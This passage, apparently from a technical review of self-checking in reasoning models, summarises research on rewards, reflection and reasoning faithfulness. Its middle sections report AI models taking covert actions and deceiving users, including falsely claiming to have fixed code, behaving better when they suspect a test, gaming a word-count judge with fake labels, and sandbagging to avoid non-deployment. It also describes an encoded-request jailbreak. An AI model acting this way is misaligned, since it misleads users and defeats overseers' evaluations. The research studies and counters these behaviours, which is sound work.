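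- Each set of tests earns the share that the reference program passes. A test with a wrong expected output therefore earns nothing.

The last of these rewards has a loophole, because it also gives full marks to a test so easy that any program would pass it. Jin and colleagues deal with this by adding the next program's reward, which is its improvement over the previous program, to the reward for each set of tests. Suppose the first program passes 60 percent of the hidden tests, four of the model's five test cases are right, and the second program passes 90 percent. The test cases get 0.8 for being right and 0.3 for the improvement, a total of 1.1. Five trivial tests that led to no improvement would get 1.0.

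A program's reward never includes the reward for the tests that follow it, and the first program's reward excludes the later rewards for improvement. This avoids the incentive to fail on the first attempt that appeared in one of the PAG experiments.

Jin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with at most three turns per problem, then tested it with up to 25. On LiveCodeBench, its accuracy rose from 34.8 percent on the first turn to 36.7 on the third and 38.7 on the last. The same model scored 32.8 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the multi-turn model reached 33.6 percent and the single-attempt model 21.0. These comparisons set 25 turns against one, so they don't show what the extra computation would have achieved if used another way.

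Revision reportedly fixed 7.5 percent of the wrong first programs on LiveCodeBench and broke none of the correct ones. Those rates would add 4.9 points, a point more than the measured gain, so revision probably did break a few correct programs. Even so, it is surprising that it broke so few. By the end of training, the reference program passed nearly 88 percent of the model's tests. If errors were independent, five tests would all be right only 53 percent of the time, and a correct program would often appear to fail. The model must therefore often keep the correct program, or return to it, after a misleading test result.

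Jin and colleagues combined programs and tests from different models to check whether the trained model's tests caused the improvement. The table gives LiveCodeBench accuracy.

| Programs written by | Tests written by | 1 turn | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 28.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Model trained on single attempts | Same model | 33.4 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Starting model | ReVeal | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
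| ReVeal | Starting model | 34.6 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 34.8 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

The model trained on single attempts gained nothing from the loop, which fits SCoRe's finding that such training doesn't teach correction. ReVeal's programs improved, but almost as much with tests written by the starting model as with ReVeal's own. ReVeal's tests added 0.3 points after five turns and 0.9 after eight. Scores varied by about 0.3 points when Jin and colleagues repeated an experiment with a related model, so only the later difference is likely to be real. Better tests seem to help by keeping the loop from stalling.

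After eight turns, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 36.1 percent with the outcome reward alone, 36.8 percent with the test reward added, and 38.0 percent with the improvement reward added instead. Using all three gave 37.7 percent. On CodeContests, where the model needed more corrections, using all three worked best, at 30.4 percent compared with 28.2 percent for the best pair of rewards.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a slow, brute-force program can pass every hidden test and earn the same reward as an efficient one. They suggest adding very large inputs and giving the model information about running time and memory use.

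### Checking a request against written rules

For questions of conduct, the nearest thing to a reference answer is a set of rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to recall safety rules and apply them before answering:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant rules in the prompt and has a model write a chain of thought and an answer that refer to them. A judge model, which also has the rules, filters the results.
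3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. The model now has to produce the rules from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying the reward.

With this method, the model's reasoning includes the written rules, whereas earlier methods used them only to label good and bad answers and left the model to infer the rules from the labels. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable payment method and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request while reasoning, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, considers the instruction to comply anyway, and refuses.

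According to OpenAI, o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Both results matter because a model can avoid harmful answers just by refusing more requests. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including its training in reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares o3 and o4-mini before and after training on a short set of rules. OpenAI did the training with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse a task that it can't complete within the rules. The researchers measured covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, in more than 180 test environments.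 Different people built the test environments and the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The effect was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception there fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. The two tests differ in what they measure and how, but OpenAI gives a possible reason for the gap. After the training, the models' chains of thought more often included remarks that they might be in a test. Removing these remarks made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore depend on the model treating the situation as a possible test.

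Training on rules can also fail to remove a model's earlier behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in reasoning models to their base models and uses that link to make answers safer at inference time.

### Reporting violations in a separate statement

A model that has broken a rule could also be trained to say so afterward. But a single reward for the whole output gives the model a reason to hide the violation, since an admission might lower the grade. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) rewards the admission separately. After the model has answered, a new message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects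 the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has to weight the reward for the proof (0.76) above the reward for the self-assessment (0.24), or the generator could give up proof quality to make the self-assessment easier. Confession training doesn't need this weighting because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

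The judge doesn't know for certain whether the model broke a rule. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. Suppose also that denying the trick would convince the confession judge half the time. An admission can point to the exact line of code, so the judge should accept it more than half the time, which gives admitting the trick a higher average reward than denying it.

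OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failed answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and eventually the model reported nearly every failure. It is easier for such a judge to confirm a wrong word count that the model has pointed out than to find one itself.

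In the main experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. The model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported, which corresponds to one minus error recall, depends on how often the model broke an instruction. If it did so in half the cases, it failed to report about 9 percent of its violations, and if it did so in a fifth, 22 percent.

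In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most confessions were already accurate. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the objective it had failed to meet and less likely to express uncertainty.

Results on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) seemed to get worse. The model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. It reported giving wrong answers but often omitted that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. That seems generous, since the motive separates sandbagging from ordinary mistakes.

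According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at revealing deliberate shortcuts than the errors self-checks usually target. They also come too late to improve the answer, and they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that the statement "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself, even if an admission may be easy to verify. The commenter expects confessions to help with blatant cheating by early advanced systems, but much less with systems that can predict which false statements they will get away with. OpenAI's experiments don't settle this, because in the word-count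 task the judge could confirm a failure by counting the words in one sentence.

### How each reward can be wrong

Even an answer key needs a program to apply it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer-checking programs differed by 41 points. Most of the difference came from how they handled spaces, not from how they interpreted mathematics. At least one program also accepted certain wrong answers consistently, depending on the size of the number. Developers can find such faults by testing the program on answers whose status they know. Without a key, the sources of error are harder to isolate:

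| Task | What the reward rests on | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in ordinary language | Mathematicians' scores, later the model's own confirmed analyses | A flaw that every analysis misses counts as a correct proof |
| Formal proofs | Lean's check of each step | The formal statement differs from the problem, or no one finds a proof |
| Programs | A reference program and hidden tests | The hidden tests are too weak, or ignore speed |
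| Conduct under written rules | A judge model's reading of the rules | The rules have gaps, or the judge misreads them |
| Confessions | A judge model's view of the evidence | A plausible denial passes |

The methods also differ in how much outside help the model has after training. ReVeal's model can still run a program in the interpreter to find out what it does, but the model writes the expected outputs itself. DeepSeekMath-V2 has only its own judgment when it works alone, and its generator started each round of training as a copy of the verifier. The two are therefore likely to miss the same gaps in a proof, even after 64 analyses.

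## How much trained self-checks add to accuracy, and what they cost

S2R and PAG put their self-checks in fixed places. In an ordinary reasoning trace, checks can come anywhere, so researchers first have to find them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark every line that states an answer to the whole problem, then graded each answer. It counts the text between one answer and the next as a single reflection, even if the reasoning model is solving the problem again by another method.

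Researchers marked the answers in reasoning traces from eight models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Human reviewers accepted 94 percent of the 426 marked answers in a sample of 100 traces, although this check didn't measure how many answers the marking missed. More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 percent of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

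The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. The fifth column is the gain as a share of the wrong first answers.

| Model | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain | Errors removed | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | +2.9 | 8% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | +2.8 | 7% | 17% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | +2.4 | 11% | 20% |
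| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | +3.1 | 15% | 21% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | +1.6 | 8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | +3.5 | 19% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | +3.0 | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | +1.5 | 14% | 30% |

Kang and colleagues report gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points and a token share of 16.8 to 47.8 percent. The last column is based on the average token counts in their appendix, which give a slightly lower range.

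The gains varied widely by benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, reflection added 6.0 points on OlympiadBench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but 2.1 on the 2025 AIME and 0.6 on the 2024 AIME and the AMC. AIME answers are whole numbers, while answers in OlympiadBench and MATH can be formulas or lists. Some first answers to OlympiadBench and MATH problems may have been incomplete or in the wrong form, and reflection may have completed or reformatted them without finding any mistake in the reasoning.

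### Checks during the reasoning

Long and colleagues' study of rechecks also covers checks that come before the first answer. They found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the model's earlier work. But when they labeled 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems for another purpose, about 30 percent had found an error. Unless they selected these rechecks to include more corrections, the share of checks that find an error depends heavily on the problems or on how the checks are labeled.

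Both studies found that models check their answers more often on easier problems. All four models that Long and colleagues tested had the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, the easiest of their benchmarks. In Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 times on the 2025 AIME. It wrote fewer tokens after its first answer on MATH-500 (2,345, compared with 3,705 on the AIME), but they made up a larger share of the trace (48 percent, compared with 23 percent). Researchers call this overthinking, meaning that a model keeps reasoning when it no longer helps.

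### What a confirmatory check is worth

A check can be useful even when it confirms an answer, because confirmation makes the answer more trustworthy, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. Even a perfect checker would have confirmed about four in five of Qwen3-8B's first answers, since 81 percent of them were right.

However, Kang and colleagues' figure of 90 percent combines harmless reflections, which repeat a correct answer, with reflections that repeat a wrong answer, in which the model missed an error.

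The paper's early-stopping experiment is better evidence of what the checks contribute. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut token use by 30 percent but lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, which means about a quarter more errors. On MATH-500, where the model seems to overthink most, stopping early halved token use but more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6 to 5.6 percent.

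The study also counts everything before the first answer as solving, although a model may catch several mistakes there. Reinforcement learning seems to encourage these early checks too. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and counted words related to checking. These words became more common both before and after the point where the right answer first appeared. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better checking.

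Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, also found that reflection works best early. They inserted prompts that pointed out an earlier error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. The model corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time while working on its first solution, but less than 5 percent of the time in later solutions, where it mostly changed the wording and kept the faulty logic.

One study concludes that later solutions do more harm than good. On the 2025 AIME, leaving out cases where all the solutions were right, Qwen3-8B's later solutions went from right to wrong in 15.5 percent of cases and from wrong to right in 5.4 percent. Kang and colleagues, however, found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model and benchmark. The results may conflict because a model can go wrong in a later solution and still return to its first answer at the end.

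### Why training on checks improves first answers

If most checks change nothing, it is puzzling that models learn so much from traces full of them. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut the traces at each of the first six answers and had the source model write a final answer from there, which gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, one per cut point. Later cuts leave longer traces, so the set cut at the sixth answer covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

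They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on six answers per trace beat training on one by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection contributed 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

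Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text shows the model several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new ones. If so, several separate solutions to each problem should work as well as checks for the same number of tokens. Another explanation is that practice in checking finished answers carries over to intermediate steps. Training on check rewards alone had such an effect, helping models recover from mistakes planted partway through a solution. The number of tokens before the first answer hardly changed, so the models can't simply have learned to think longer before answering.

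The experiment provides little evidence about learning to correct. Every cut trace ended in the right answer, even when it was cut at its first answer, so the examples contained few corrections, if any. To address this, Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace with a correction and a trace with only confirmations. They varied the share of problems represented by the corrective trace.

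| Corrective traces | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrong answers corrected | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

The correction rate is the chance that the next answer is right when the current one is wrong. Neither rate shows a trend. However, the training was supervised fine-tuning on another model's mistakes, which the SCoRe experiments had already shown to be a poor way to teach correction.

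Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training left fewer wrong first answers to correct, so reflection still corrected a somewhat larger share of them. SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points on second attempts also shows that reinforcement learning can teach correction when the training targets it.

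### Stopping early and suppressing rechecks

To stop a model at its first answer, software has to recognize that answer as the model writes. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this sentence by sentence. A second classifier uses only the problem to predict whether reflection is likely to correct something. If so, the model may continue to its third answer. With both classifiers, Qwen3-8B used 24.5 percent fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. More cautious settings reduced tokens by 12 percent and accuracy by one point, while more aggressive ones reduced tokens by 41 percent and accuracy by eight points. Other methods use signals from inside the model to decide when to stop.

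Long and colleagues let the model continue but interrupt its rechecks. When a classifier detects the start of a recheck, their program looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection of 10,000. If more than 80 percent of them found nothing, it inserts a sentence stating that the result needs no further checking and that the model should proceed. The wording matters, because the model often started another recheck after a plain "No need to check".

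| Model | Suppressing every recheck | Tokens saved | Suppressing selected rechecks | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | 11% | +0.5 points | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | 11% | −0.9 points | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | 13% | +0.6 points | 9% |

Selecting which rechecks to suppress clearly helps, because it keeps most of the token savings and avoids most of the accuracy loss. The small accuracy gains for two models are less certain, since the effect on individual benchmarks ranged from −2.9 to +4.2 points. Long and colleagues argue that their method is gentler than stopping at the first answer, because stopping there removes changes of strategy as well as rechecks. But stopping at the first answer saves more than twice as many tokens. At Kang and colleagues' cautious setting, early stopping reduced accuracy about as much as suppressing every recheck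 did, for similar token savings.

A cruder method penalizes the words that usually introduce more reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that this shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 9 percent and raised its average accuracy by 2.1 points. About four fifths of the improvement came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 30.8 to 39.4 percent. Accuracy on programming stayed at 17.5 percent. In a version of the model compressed by storing its parameters at lower precision, the penalty removed 23 percent of the text, again without reducing accuracy.

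### Training with length penalties

Training can also make the model stop sooner. The obvious way is to subtract a penalty for every token from the reward, but a badly chosen penalty can favor shorter responses even when more of them are wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, the average response shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

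Length penalties can fail to shorten responses. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a simple length penalty and found that responses became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because wrong responses grew. When they rewarded length instead, responses became more repetitive late in training. They also found that length mattered mostly on problems the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. On these problems, accuracy was highest for responses near the average length of the correct ones and lower for much shorter or longer responses.

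Their method, CARE, therefore rewards shorter responses on some problems and longer ones on others. For each problem, it sorts 16 responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward includes a length penalty if the shorter half is more accurate and a length bonus if the longer half is. If the halves are equally accurate, length doesn't affect the reward. CARE therefore doesn't penalize idle checks on problems that the model always solves, although they are common there.

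With Qwen3-8B, CARE averaged 59.6 percent on four benchmarks using 7,707 tokens, compared with 58.6 percent and 8,371 tokens for ordinary GRPO. The untrained model scored 52.9 percent using 11,200 tokens, but it is a poor baseline because He et al. cut responses off at 16,384 tokens. Its AIME responses averaged around 13,000 tokens, so many were probably cut off before they finished. The untrained model scored 45.7 percent on the 2025 AIME in these tests, compared with 70.8 percent in Kang et al.'s tests.

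Wei and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO assigns credit. The updates for idle checks cancel out only if such checks are equally common in right and wrong traces. But early in training, right traces already repeated their answer more often than wrong traces for the same problem. Idle checks therefore share the credit for the right answer, and training makes them more common.

Their remedy, dynamic rollout editing, shortens the training traces:

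1. A program finds the earliest sentence at which it can extract the right answer from the trace.
2. Starting there, it looks for a point where the model can stop and still give that answer.
3. It removes the rest of the reasoning, and the model writes a new final response.
4. The edited trace scores 1, a right but unedited trace scores 0, and a wrong trace scores −1.

The loss for the original trace leaves out the beginning that both versions share, so training doesn't discourage the reasoning that led to the answer. Across three Qwen3 models, this method cut thinking tokens by 22 to 28 percent and changed average accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 points. One weakness is that the program needs the answer key to choose where to stop. The model learns to stop after right answers, but it won't have the key when people use it, so it may also stop sooner after wrong ones.

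In the same tests, GRPO with an ordinary length penalty used only 2 to 6 percent fewer tokens than the untrained models and scored 1.0 to 1.6 points lower. GRPO without the penalty also scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower, so the penalty wasn't the only cause of the drop.

Several of these methods have results for Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks and token limits differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

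| Method | Compared with | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer | Unmodified model | 30% | −3.8 |
| Stop at the first or third answer | Unmodified model | 25% | −2.9 |
| Suppress every recheck | Unmodified model | 11% | −1.4 |
| Suppress selected rechecks | Unmodified model | 9% | +0.5 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | Unmodified model | 4% | −1.0 |
| Dynamic rollout editing | Unmodified model | 22% | +0.2 |
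| CARE | Ordinary GRPO | 8% | +1.0 |

Training a model to stop after a verified answer gives the best combination of accuracy and reasoning length here, probably because the model can adapt to shorter reasoning, which it can't do if it is interrupted without being trained.

Other recent work also varies the penalty within a trace. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalizes points of high uncertainty only once a trace is longer than an efficient one for the same problem. In its best reported results, reasoning was 52.9 percent shorter and mean accuracy was 3.8 percent higher. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) lowers the penalty on steps that work out constraints and raises it on repeated sentences. Its gain was much smaller. It used 3.1 percent fewer tokens than a method that already penalized individual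 tokens, with the same accuracy of about 62 percent.

### Beyond mathematics

Models trained on mathematics to use fewer thinking tokens also use fewer in some other subjects. Dynamic rollout editing used only mathematical training problems, but it cut Qwen3-8B's thinking tokens by 23 percent on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 59.3 to 61.0 percent. On programming, it cut them by only 8 percent. There is less evidence that self-checks help outside mathematics, and much of it comes from prompting models to review their answers.

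*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on medical questions with up to ten rounds of reflection. Accuracy usually leveled off after a few rounds, and GPT-4o mini's scores went up and down. On HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found, as the formula for the net change predicts, that reflection helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right.

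Tasks with no single right answer are even harder. In the trick-question study, Weatherhead and colleagues found that reflection raised the share of valid questions from 17 to 28 percent when models had to invent them, and from 29 to about 60 percent when models could adapt existing puzzles. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others.

Specific outside feedback makes a large difference. In *DecompGym* (2026), where AI agents design algorithms that split up a problem, a judge explains why an attempt failed. Retries that used this explanation succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for fresh attempts. The agents also saw their previous program when retrying, so the explanation may not account for the whole gain. One model, GPT-6 Luna, did equally well over the first three attempts without the explanation or the previous program.

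Extra reasoning helps least when a model has misread an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four similar versions. Its strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. Higher effort lengthens all of the reasoning, so this isn't a direct test of self-checks. The visual gain is probably small because the model reasons from its first reading of the image, and a check based on the same misreading will confirm the mistake.

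About 73 percent of wrong answers in the test were visual errors, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) requires models to scan an image or trace a path through it. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of its 85 problems (10.6 percent) at its highest effort, while people averaged 96.1 percent. Newer models read images more accurately. On Kelly and colleagues' visual questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2 percent.

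Some of the other failures would have been easy to catch. Smaller models made nearly all of the 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of these errors, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

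## Testing whether a written self-check affects the answer

Written reasoning doesn't always determine a model's answer. A model can work out the right result and then give a different final answer. Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A self-check is performative if it looks like checking but has no effect on the answer.

Three questions about a self-check are easy to confuse. In the opening example, the model confirmed its answer of 47 by writing "Are there really 6?" and recounting the multiples of 15.

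- **Did the check change the answer?** No. It was 47 before and after.
- **Could the check have changed the answer?** Perhaps. If the model had first counted seven multiples of 15, the recount might have exposed the mistake.
- **Did the stated doubt match the model's internal state?** The words suggest uncertainty, but the model may already have been nearly certain of 47.

Counting confirmatory checks, as in the previous section, only shows how often the answer changed. The other questions need experiments.

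### Forcing an early answer

In one test, the tester cuts off the trace just before the check, adds a cue such as "The final result is", and records the model's answer and its probability. The tester then repeats this with the trace cut off just after the check. If the most likely answer is 53 before the check and 47 after it, the answer changed during the check.

A check may be useful even if it leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the cause may be the extra computation that the added tokens gave the model, rather than the content of the check. The cue used to prompt for an answer can also produce one that the model would not have given if it had continued normally.

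A cruder version compares the model's answers with full reasoning and with none. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) did this on 100 GSM8K problems and counted the reasoning as faithful if the two answers differed. As Mehta acknowledges, this tests whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any effect. Because only a changed answer counts, the test labels careful reasoning on an easy problem unfaithful and accepts reasoning that leads the model away from the right answer.

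The scores can also be unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one attempt per problem and 0.89 with five. Mehta scored each attempt separately, so the number of attempts should hardly affect the score. The most likely explanation is a measurement fault, such as wrongly extracted answers or attempts cut off at the 1,024-token limit.

### Reading correctness from internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from them, such as whether the model's current answer is right. Researchers train the probe on traces with known outcomes and test it on new ones. The probe can track the model's state without interrupting the reasoning, but it shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

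Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces from six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each piece, then trained probes to predict the grade from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece. On new problems from the same data set, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on the AIME.

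Probes transferred well between similar tasks but poorly between different ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.80 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on MATH. It reached only 0.56 on logic puzzles, where 0.5 is chance.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy on MATH peaked at 79 percent and was only 14 points lower a tenth of the way into a piece. Some of this early signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem, because a probe that recognizes easy problems can predict right answers without detecting anything about the reasoning.

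Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model once the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct. This cut token use on MATH by about 24 percent and lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't fully use this information.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar difference between activations and text. Their probe of the activations separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. But they couldn't use the probe's signal to fix the errors, and they describe it as "diagnostic, not causal". Finding a sign of error in the activations therefore doesn't show that a self-check will use it.

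Stated confidence can still carry a little information. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. For obscure facts, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with whether the model had known the fact beforehand, which explains about 2 percent of the variation. The written arguments were less informative, because a model's two arguments were nearly as similar when it reached opposite answers to the same question as when it reached the same answer twice.

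### When the answer is settled early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answers and probes to find when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settle on an answer. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of mostly recall questions from 57 subjects. Each question has four options, and the probe predicted which one the model would finally choose. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial reasoning and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

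On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance, and for R1 they improved at about the same rate.

Their gap measure is the difference between how quickly the reader's accuracy rises over a trace and how quickly the accuracy of the probe or forced answer rises. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it.

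| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU. Among R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the final MMLU answer was generally easier to predict early for the larger models, probably because they know more of the answers without reasoning.

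A later check can still change an early answer, though some checks are performative. In one trace, R1 became 90 percent confident in an answer that relied on Python 2. It then noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. In another trace, R1 was over 90 percent confident from the start about the meaning of "New World Order", but it still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

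Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark passages of backtracking, sudden realization or reconsideration in R1's MMLU traces. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 marked passages per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the others. The researchers conclude that the passages usually reflect real uncertainty.

The abstract's claim that these passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence is stronger than these figures support. If both groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the passages would be in the consistently confident traces. Harder questions could also cause more doubt and more reconsideration, so the difference doesn't show that the written passages helped.

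The evidence on timing is inconsistent. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer within ten paragraphs of a marked passage. On MMLU, R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often after such a change as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the passages tended to come before the changes. The results also varied substantially with the window size and threshold. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a written reconsideration causes a change of answer or describes one that has already happened.

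On MMLU, stopping R1 early, when the probe reached 95 percent confidence, saved 68 percent of tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent saved half the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The savings given in the abstract are up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds. The probe's output is one of four options, so it can't answer open-ended questions.

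### Deleting or altering a check

A tester can find out whether a check affects the answer by deleting it, letting the model continue, and comparing the results with continuations of the unedited trace. Changing numbers in the check is subtler because it preserves the check's length and style.

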